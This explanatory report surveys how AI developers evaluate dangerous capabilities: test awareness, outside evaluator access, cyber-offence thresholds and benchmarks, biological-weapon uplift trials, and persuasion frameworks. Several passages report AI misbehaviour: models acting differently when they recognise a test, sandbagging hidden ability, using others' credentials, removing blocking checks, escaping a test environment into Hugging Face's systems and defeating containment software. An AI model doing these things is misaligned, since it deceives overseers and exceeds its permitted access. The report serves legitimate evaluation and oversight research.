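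The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed their scores substantially. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, but the finding means that testers can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount when they don't know whether it raised or lowered the score.

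How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on the conclusion the developer wants to draw. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that bad behaviour stays below some limit is much less reliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test cases, where the limit is 10%. If awareness of the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. Repeating the test won't reveal this, because every repetition contains the same clues. Testers have to vary how much the situation resembles a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

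The problem also returns with each new model, because a setting that looked real to one model may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that deliberately search for failures. Infobae reports that those audits caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

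### What outside testers can see

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a particular result, but they usually have less access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals and train it on chosen examples. White-box access gives them full access to the internals.

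Most outside evaluators get only black-box access, which doesn't allow them to train the model. In the sandbagging experiment, only training reliably recovered hidden ability. An outside team could therefore run its tests correctly and still miss an ability that the developer could have uncovered by training the model on a single example.

Evaluators often have little time as well. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues find that with three weeks or less, testers can usually spot obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A week is far too short for most uplift studies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before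 launch.

Developers have some good reasons to limit outside evaluators' access and testing time. Deeper access could leak trade secrets or methods for defeating safeguards, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. A longer testing period may also mean evaluating a version that differs from the one the company releases. Having evaluators work in the developer's offices avoids some of these problems, because the sensitive material stays on site.

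METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the investigators couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

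The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously and developers to give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request for information. Evaluators could then report what they weren't able to check, which readers need to know before they are reassured by a finding of no problems.

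## Cyber offence

Testers can measure hacking more directly than most dangerous abilities, because an attempt to break into a practice computer either works or fails, and it harms nobody. Cyber offence is also the domain in which OpenAI announced that a model had reached the top level of its framework. But developers define the danger in different ways, and their best tests still leave out much of what would stop a real attack.

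### Where developers draw the line

The main frameworks describe the following cyber thresholds. A "hardened" system is one whose owners have added protections beyond the usual ones.

| Framework | What the model would have to do | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | How hardened is "reasonably"? |
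| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | How many is "many"? |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much help, and how much harm? |
| Meta, High | Contribute substantially to a ruinous attack on an organisation with typical security, to the discovery of flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, or to mass fraud | What counts as "substantially"? |
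| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Yellow line: make possible a concrete scenario that could lead to an unacceptable outcome. Red line: the outcome itself | Which scenarios do the analysts write? |

Anthropic's 2025 policy had no separate cyber threshold, so hacking ability alone couldn't trigger a higher level of protection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a further set of risk tiers for cyber offence.

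OpenAI's thresholds are the easiest to test because they describe things a model can attempt in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to what people fear, but its staff have to argue from test results to expected harm. The company does specify a baseline for this threshold, a world without generative AI, but it may still consider rival models when it judges the remaining risk.

### Helping an attacker and acting alone

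A model can help a person hack, or it can do the hacking itself once somebody gives it a goal. Shanghai AI Lab calls the first uplift and the second autonomy. Uplift lets gangs that already attack hospitals work faster and lets people who couldn't have managed an attack before try one. With autonomy, a shortage of skilled hackers no longer limits the number of attacks, because one gang can run many copies of the model at once.

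Suppose a model can advise a half-trained gang well enough to get them into a hospital's network, but fails when it works alone. It might cross Google DeepMind's threshold, which is about uplift, but stay below OpenAI's High threshold, where both examples involve automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and warns that models could help human hackers enormously before they automate anything. OpenAI could answer that its wording covers any removal of bottlenecks and mentions automation only as an example, but naming uplift separately would make that explicit.

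The same skills also help protect computers, because defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it. Shanghai AI Lab has set an attacking model against a defending one. The attacker breaks into a practice system and reports how, the defender uses the report to repair the code, and the attacker tries again. The lab counts a repair as genuine only if the attack fails and the service still works, since switching the system off would also stop the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models.

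Google DeepMind expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It therefore recommends protecting such a model's weights with a level of security aimed mainly at stopping insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, though it accepts that governments might also want to steal them. It thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

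That is a reasonable argument if defenders get equally good models in time and act on what they find. The second condition is harder to meet. A software company might repair a flaw within days, but a hospital that installs the update six months later is exposed until then, and an attacker can learn from the published repair where the flaw was.

### Capture-the-flag exercises

The weakest evidence in common use comes from hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag exercises. The model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof of success. The puzzles take little effort to run, and a program can mark them.

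Scores have risen fast. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Less than a year later, OpenAI had retired its internal exercise because models scored too close to the maximum for it to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had also retired CVE-Bench, another test it had used to judge whether models were High.

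Every puzzle in a cyber test has a solution, so a model can assume there is a flaw to find. Shanghai AI Lab calls this assumption a "presumption of guilt" and thinks it makes models look more dangerous than they are. A real attacker doesn't know which of a hospital's computers, if any, has a usable flaw, and may waste days on the wrong one.

The lab uses puzzles to measure uplift, or how much the model helps a person. This is questionable because the model works through the puzzles alone.

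### Simulated networks

Practice networks restore some of the difficulty of a real attack. The model has to find the vulnerable computer among secure ones, break in, and use it to reach the next. The hospital gang would have to do the same, so these results are much more relevant to the threat model.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models and found that none had crossed its yellow line for cyber offence. It published a harder set of tests in February 2026, after expanding its PACEbench benchmark to 32 environments. Models had up to five attempts at each task. The table shows scores for three of the ten models the lab lists, where 1 is a perfect score.

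| Setting | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computer with a known flaw | 17 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.470 |
| Several computers, often including sound ones | 7 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.160 |
| A chain of computers, each reached through the last | 5 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| A known flaw behind an up-to-date firewall | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Weighted total | 32 | 0.335 | 0.280 | 0.161 |

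Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total. It solved ten of the 17 single-computer tasks but did much worse when it had to work out where to attack. No model completed the longest chain, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first computer but got no further.

Shanghai AI Lab contradicts itself about the firewall results. It writes that no model succeeded in any defended task, but its table gives three models a score of 0.333, which would normally mean one success in three. Claude Sonnet 4.5's total includes that score and would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27 without it. The table may count partial progress. The lab says it scores each task as 0 or 1, but that rule can't produce a score of 0.067 on five tasks. Until the lab explains the difference, these figures aren't good evidence that models can or can't get past a modern firewall.

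Models have also improved since. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%. Irregular's scenarios differ from PACEbench's, so the two sets of scores can't be combined into a trend, but the finding that models get lost in long attacks is out of date.

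These practice networks mostly lack people defending them. A hospital may have a firewall that blocks suspicious traffic automatically, but also staff who notice a strange login at night, disconnect the computer and change the passwords. An attacker who has to avoid their attention can't try everything to see what works, as a model can in a practice network. Meta accounts for this in its threat scenarios by including, as one of the enabling abilities, running a whole intrusion against a large organisation without setting off its alarms.

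There is some evidence that evading detection is harder for models than other parts of an attack. In Irregular's shorter tests, Astra's average success rate was 100% in both finding flaws and simulated network attacks, but 52% in evasion. A model that fails to stay hidden about half the time could still do great harm to organisations whose systems nobody monitors, which probably include many small hospitals and local councils.

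### Unknown flaws in real software

A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Finding one and turning it into a working attack is the strongest evidence of a model's ability that a laboratory can produce, because the model can't have memorised the answer and has succeeded against software whose makers were trying to keep attackers out.

Tests based on known flaws are less convincing, as OpenAI found with ExploitBench. This benchmark tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 old flaws in the part of a web browser that runs code from websites. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. But in one task it failed to use the flaw it had been given and succeeded with a different one it had seen in training, so OpenAI concluded that the score might be inflated.

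It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

A zero-day is still some distance from a catastrophe. The laboratory gives the model source code, a quiet place to work and as many attempts as it needs. An attacker would then have to deliver the attack to a particular victim, avoid detection and do something harmful, all before the software's makers release a repair. Evidence about real software therefore answers a different question from evidence about networks, and a developer needs both:

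| Evidence | What success shows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | The model has separate hacking skills | Uncertainty about where the flaw is; long plans; defenders |
| Simulated network | The model can combine those skills into a long attack | Usually new flaws; people who respond |
| Zero-day in real software | The model can defeat protections that people rely on | A particular victim; people who respond |

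### How Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's path from High to Critical shows how these kinds of evidence work in practice.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Said it was planning as though each new model could reach High |
| February 2026 | Deployed the first model that it treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra |
| 1 September 2026 | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |

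The warning came from benchmark results and expert opinion. OpenAI reached its August conclusion within days of seeing Astra's coding and cybersecurity results jump. For the September decision, it also had tests on real, widely used products.

In these tests, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. Up to 64 subagents could work on the problem. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. This restriction matters because an expert can supply most of the skill in an attack by suggesting where to look.

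Astra's first target was a browser. In 29 hours, it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

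Irregular's results support the same conclusion. On a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI also tested both models against 22 pieces of software similar to those that help contain its own models. Astra defeated ten and Sol defeated one. OpenAI points out that further layers of protection surround this software, but the result is uncomfortable because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

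#### How long the warning lasted

Twenty-five days passed between the "cannot rule out" and "meets" assessments, much less than the months that strong safeguards can take to build. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the meantime.

The High rating could count as an earlier warning, since it came about six months before the August announcement. OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against misuse since the rating. But the rating gave little indication of how close Critical was, since the February 2026 model and GPT-5.6 Sol were both rated High. The step from Sol to Astra was large, from 34 challenges to 86 on Irregular's set and from one to ten on OpenAI's containment software. An alert threshold between High and Critical could have given more notice, but not if it were based on the retired capture-the-flag exercise.

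#### Whether the wording settled the matter

OpenAI's definition told its testers what to look for, but whether the results met it was still a matter of judgement. The definition specifies attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's own experts describe success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results give more support for "many", but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

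The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened". Astra also had web access in OpenAI's tests but no public internet access in Irregular's. Either explanation would mean that "hardened", a key term in the threshold, has no fixed meaning.

The condition "without human intervention" is nearly as awkward to apply. The experts gave Astra no technical help, but a person noticed that the first browser was an easier target than the real one and had the model try again. OpenAI told the public that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is a lower bar than the one in the framework.

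The decision to rate Astra Critical was still reasonable. Astra broke into current versions of products that a great many people depend on, and rating it only High because of a dispute over the word "many" would have been reckless. OpenAI has since given a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rating. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued from the same results that Astra fell short. The commentary on OpenAI's 2025 framework described the Critical threshold as sounding extremely high, and a model reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

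More exact wording would make the threshold depend less on the company's character. For example, a framework could list ten kinds of widely used product and set the threshold at a model that, given only a goal and standard tools, produces working attacks on the current public versions of any three within a week. These numbers are invented and the right ones would be debatable, but outsiders could check whether a model had met such a threshold.

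### From test scores to an estimate of loss

Analysts can also use step-by-step risk modelling, of the kind Campos and colleagues recommend, to estimate how much damage a model would cause. Experts first judge an attacker's chances of success at each step. The analysts then multiply those chances together, and multiply the result by the number of attempts and the cost of a successful attack.

The figures below are invented, for ransomware attacks on hospitals in one country.

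| Part of the estimate | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of going on to reach the main systems | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of shutting them down before staff respond | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks a year | 2 | 9 |
| Yearly loss, at $20 million an attack | $40 million | $180 million |

Experts use benchmark scores to estimate the second column of percentages. If the model can cross practice networks that stop most criminals, they might raise their estimate of the chance of reaching the main systems from 10% to 30%. The size of that increase is a matter of opinion, because nobody has observed what happens to real gangs when a model's score rises by ten points. Analysts can ask several experts, have them compare their reasons, and let them revise their answers, but this doesn't produce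 the missing data.

Uncertainty in the inputs compounds. Suppose the true value of each of the five inputs in the right-hand column (the attempts, the three chances and the cost) could be double or half its estimate. If all five are double, the true loss is 32 times the estimate, or $5.76 billion. If all five are half, it is under $6 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a more typical range is about $38 million to $850 million. But they may well not be independent, because an expert who thinks AI is overrated will probably give low answers for every step.

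The two columns show successful attacks becoming 4.5 times as common in this example. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the cost of an attack, provided that the model leaves both unchanged. A developer could therefore reasonably have some confidence in the ratio but very little in the dollar figure.

The most important evidence missing from the risk model is from tests with active defenders. The chance of shutting down the systems before staff respond stays at 50% in both columns, because tests without active defenders give the experts no reason to change it. If an AI model could stay hidden well enough to raise that chance to 90%, the yearly loss would be $324 million instead of $180 million.

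An estimate like this suits OpenAI's High threshold better than its Critical one. High concerns a larger volume of familiar attacks, for which insurers and police have at least some records. Critical includes new kinds of attack on military or industrial systems, and adding up hospital ransoms is almost no help in estimating the chance of one. Analysts would need a separate model of a rare attack, with no past cases to calibrate it, and the range of plausible answers would be even wider.

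## Biological and chemical weapons

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon, so developers rely on harmless substitutes such as quizzes, written plans and safe experiments. Unlike a hacking test, which can produce a working attack on real software, these tests require someone to judge how much closer the result brings a person to a weapon. That judgement has become difficult because models now match experts on many written tests, while the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit for beginners.

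### Known weapons and new ones

A model could let many more people make weapons that specialists already know how to make, or help specialists make new ones. Anthropic calls its thresholds for these dangers CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds make a similar division, but Critical also covers a model that could carry out the whole production process through laboratory equipment.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is for | Baseline for comparison | Severity |
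|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining known weapons, and using them | None in the threshold | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates | Creating and using new weapons without a world-leading specialist | For example, the best models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
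| OpenAI High | People with basic relevant training | Creating known threats | Tools of about 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, from the general criteria |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or the model working alone | Creating a new threat, or completing the production process | Tools of about 2021, from the general criteria | For new threats, comparable to the most dangerous known agents |
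| Google DeepMind, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Attacks in the company's reference scenarios | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" |
| Meta CB 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Known weapons | A world without general-purpose AI | Medium impact |
| Meta CB 2 | Highly skilled groups | Weapons equivalent to known ones | A world without general-purpose AI | High impact |
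| Meta CB 3 | Highly skilled groups with extensive resources | New biological weapons | A world without general-purpose AI | High impact |

The similar names are confusing, because Anthropic's CB-2 is closest to Meta's CB 3.

A threshold needs to specify the attacker because the same help benefits some attackers much more than others. A clear explanation of a standard technique might greatly improve a beginner's chances of success, but it wouldn't help a professor who already knows the technique.

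The choice of baseline can change the conclusion just as much. Suppose 2% of beginners complete a difficult task with 2021 tools, 6% with existing models, and 7% with a new model. A developer could honestly report that the new model makes success 3.5 times as likely as it was in 2021, or about 1.2 times as likely as it is with existing models.

Without a stated severity, help with a poison that could kill a dozen people would count the same as help with a pandemic.

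CB-2 specifies all three, mostly in footnotes. Anthropic estimates that only a few hundred people in the world have the missing specialist's expertise. Testers still have to decide whether a model can "functionally substitute" for that specialist. This wording dates from May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the previous version covered assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. But the new wording seems to set a higher threshold, since a model could help a team considerably without replacing the specialist it lacks.

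### From a written answer to a weapon

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, produce and test the agent, and release it. Guerra thinks researchers can't easily test the risk of the whole path, so they rely on snapshots of parts of it.

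**Knowledge questions** are the easiest tests to run. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models on hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, and on whether they refused to share it. The lab couldn't rule out that most of them were in its yellow zone, but said it would need detailed threat modelling to claim more. A high score shows that a model knows something dangerous, but not that attackers were held back by a lack of knowledge or that a person could act on the answer.

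The refusals are also less reassuring than they look because 13 of the 18 models had downloadable weights. Guerra's team at RAND tested several such models and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

**Troubleshooting questions** ask why an experiment went wrong. They are closer to practical skill because the answers often come from experience. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But an expert wrote those questions and picked out the relevant details. A beginner may not notice that an experiment has failed, or may describe the problem so badly that the model gives the wrong advice.

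Some newer tests also require a model to use software. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and programming, leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. Robots could eventually make a beginner's lack of manual skill matter less, but success at one routine procedure doesn't show that a model could manage a long project in which several things go wrong.

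In **planning exercises**, people write a plan for a whole attack, and experts grade it. These exercises can show whether a model's help remains useful across many steps, but they can't show that the plan would work or that the person who wrote it could carry it out.

**Supervised laboratory work** is the only one of these methods that tests people's hands-on skills, but they work with harmless materials in a laboratory that the organisers supply.

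### Two precautionary decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 based on tests that included expert red teaming, virology tasks and an exercise in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. In the exercise, participants who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the level of help that required them. According to a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

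The exercise was good evidence that Opus 4 improved people's plans, but much weaker evidence that those people could have made a weapon. In March 2025, Anthropic had reported that even the best plan from an earlier exercise contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer to complete tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in this domain and described the rating as a precaution.

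### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

While OpenAI was making that decision, a trial in Massachusetts was addressing the missing step. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless.

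The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each one came from.

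The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks:

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. That comparison is weaker evidence than one that includes all participants, because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

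The models did seem to help people make progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models. That group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so models may instead have made success less likely.

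These results surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted without seeing them that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

### Do the written tests warn too early?

The trial could mean that written tests trigger warnings too early. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which people worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The laboratory estimate was only 1.4 times, so much of the advantage may disappear when people have to handle real materials.

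The participants' own accounts are consistent with this. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching a technique teaches things that a written explanation can't. The group with models also found them less useful as the weeks went on.

On this reading, an expert-level score on a written test is weak evidence that a model has reached CB-1 or High. It could still be a good early warning, but nobody knows how long before those thresholds it comes. A developer that can't tell whether it has three months or three years will either rush its safeguards or get used to ignoring the warning.

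### Was the trial too small, or were its models too old?

The trial may also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but only nine people in the whole trial did. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

How much uplift the trial rules out depends on whether uplift is measured as an absolute or a relative change in the success rate. By a standard calculation from the main result, the true difference in success rates is between about −10 and +7 percentage points. That range excludes a 25-point gain on the core sequence, the level the Berkeley researchers would consider intolerable. But the same result is compatible with models making success up to 2.6 times as likely.

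The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model diagnose a problem. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. A determined attacker might learn to use them better. But using models more doesn't seem to have been enough, since the people who used them most in the laboratory were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

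Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If this advice caused some of the beginners' failures, the result may not hold for more accurate models, which could help beginners a lot even if their skills stayed the same. A better model might not help much if the beginners failed only because they were clumsy.

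Participants started with the models available in June 2025 and got GPT-5 only in August. Models have changed since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites later work showing that frontier models can accurately guide a user through making a known virus. This doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the steps, but accurate guidance removes one of the obstacles seen in the conversations.

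Both explanations are probably partly right. The written tests exaggerated what beginners could do in a laboratory with the models of mid-2025, and experts who had relied on those tests were right to lower their estimates. Because Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, the result also suggests that Anthropic's precaution came before the danger it was meant to prevent. Anthropic couldn't have known that, because the trial's results appeared almost nine months after it released the model. The results don't justify removing protections from the much stronger models available now.

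A larger effect in a future trial wouldn't imply a proportional increase in outbreaks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it makes explicit an assumption about how uplift relates to real-world risk that developers usually leave unstated.

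### Repeating the trial

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of creating a leading biology benchmark. Finding staff was harder than finding funding, since the project took four people more than a year.

This schedule depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. After a worrying result, a developer could tighten the safeguards on its own servers but not on weights that people had already downloaded, so it would need the evidence to support releasing weights before it released them.

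### The models of 2026

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Developers therefore still judge new models mainly by written tests and expert opinion.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological or chemical weapons, but acknowledged uncertainty. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. These decisions leave open whether either model would get a beginner through the laboratory work. The answer no longer affects which protections apply to the company's most capable models, so it is more pressing to know how close they are to CB-2.

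There is less evidence on trained scientists, and some of it is more worrying. Anthropic tested how much Claude Mythos Preview and other models helped biologists with PhDs write protocols for virology and catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. If the score is a fair measure of the quality of an attack plan, the gain of 27 points on a 100-point scale is just above the Berkeley limit of 25. However, graders considered none of the plans fully viable, and helping biologists write better protocols is far from replacing one of the world's leading specialists.

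Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, relying heavily on experts who found that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Their findings are relevant, but only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, the choice of experts could easily affect the conclusion, and another developer would struggle to reproduce it.

OpenAI has also begun to test abilities that matter more to scientists than to beginners. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three new evaluations:

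- Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen the answers in training.
- EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent methods for prediction problems in biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately.
- A simulation by Sequitur Research measures how much of a laboratory project the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms.

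OpenAI describes the first two as exploratory, and Sequitur's simulation is also exploratory. Good results would suggest that a model could contribute to original research, which a new weapon would require. They wouldn't show that it could help with the particular steps that limit weapons development. A simulation also leaves out the contaminated samples and faulty equipment that the novices faced.

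Warning signs have also come from real use. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), though the same research may have had a legitimate purpose. The best laboratory evidence, however, concerns beginners rather than scientists like these. METR points out that a trial with trained biologists would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work would need closer supervision.

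## Persuasion and manipulation

The main frameworks agree least about persuasion. Developers disagree about whether to set a red line for it at all, whereas nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons and the disagreement is about where to set the line.

OpenAI tracked persuasion under its Preparedness Framework from 2023 until April 2025, when it adopted criteria that tend to leave out slow harms and moved persuasion out of the framework. It said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. These measures can still catch propagandists, but the usage ban can't restrain OpenAI itself, and a persuasion test result can no longer block a release under the framework.

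Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a critical level for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues write that a model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably result in extra harm "at severe scale". The level came from the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

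The European Union's code of practice also names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. Shanghai AI Lab sets lines for manipulation because it fears large shifts in public attitudes that would undermine informed decisions and spread misinformation. Meta's current framework has no threshold for persuasion, though its fraud scenario depends on AI winning victims' trust. The framework could therefore cover a chatbot used for fraud but might not cover one used for propaganda. SaferAI noted in 2025 that Meta doesn't explain its exclusions.

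### Why the line is hard to define

Persuasion is legal and mostly harmless, as when a doctor talks a patient out of smoking or a charity asks for money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Manipulation gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion gives them facts and reasons to weigh for themselves.

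This definition depends on the means, while others depend on the result. If a chatbot tries to frighten a man into buying a useless food supplement, the attempt wrongs him by bypassing his judgement, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm. If he buys it, the wasted money is outcome harm. If he ignores the chatbot, there is only process harm. The EU's AI Act and code of practice define manipulation mainly by its outcomes, and the Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues want developers to measure both kinds of harm, partly because a model's behaviour is what they can reliably observe before release.

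Outcomes are especially hard to judge in politics, where people disagree about what is good for a voter. Suppose a popular chatbot gives slightly slanted answers about a referendum on pensions, and 2 in every 100 people who discuss it with the chatbot change their vote. Nobody is obviously injured, most users never notice, and no single conversation decides the result. There may be no event, like an attack on a hospital on a known date, that shows the model has crossed a red line.

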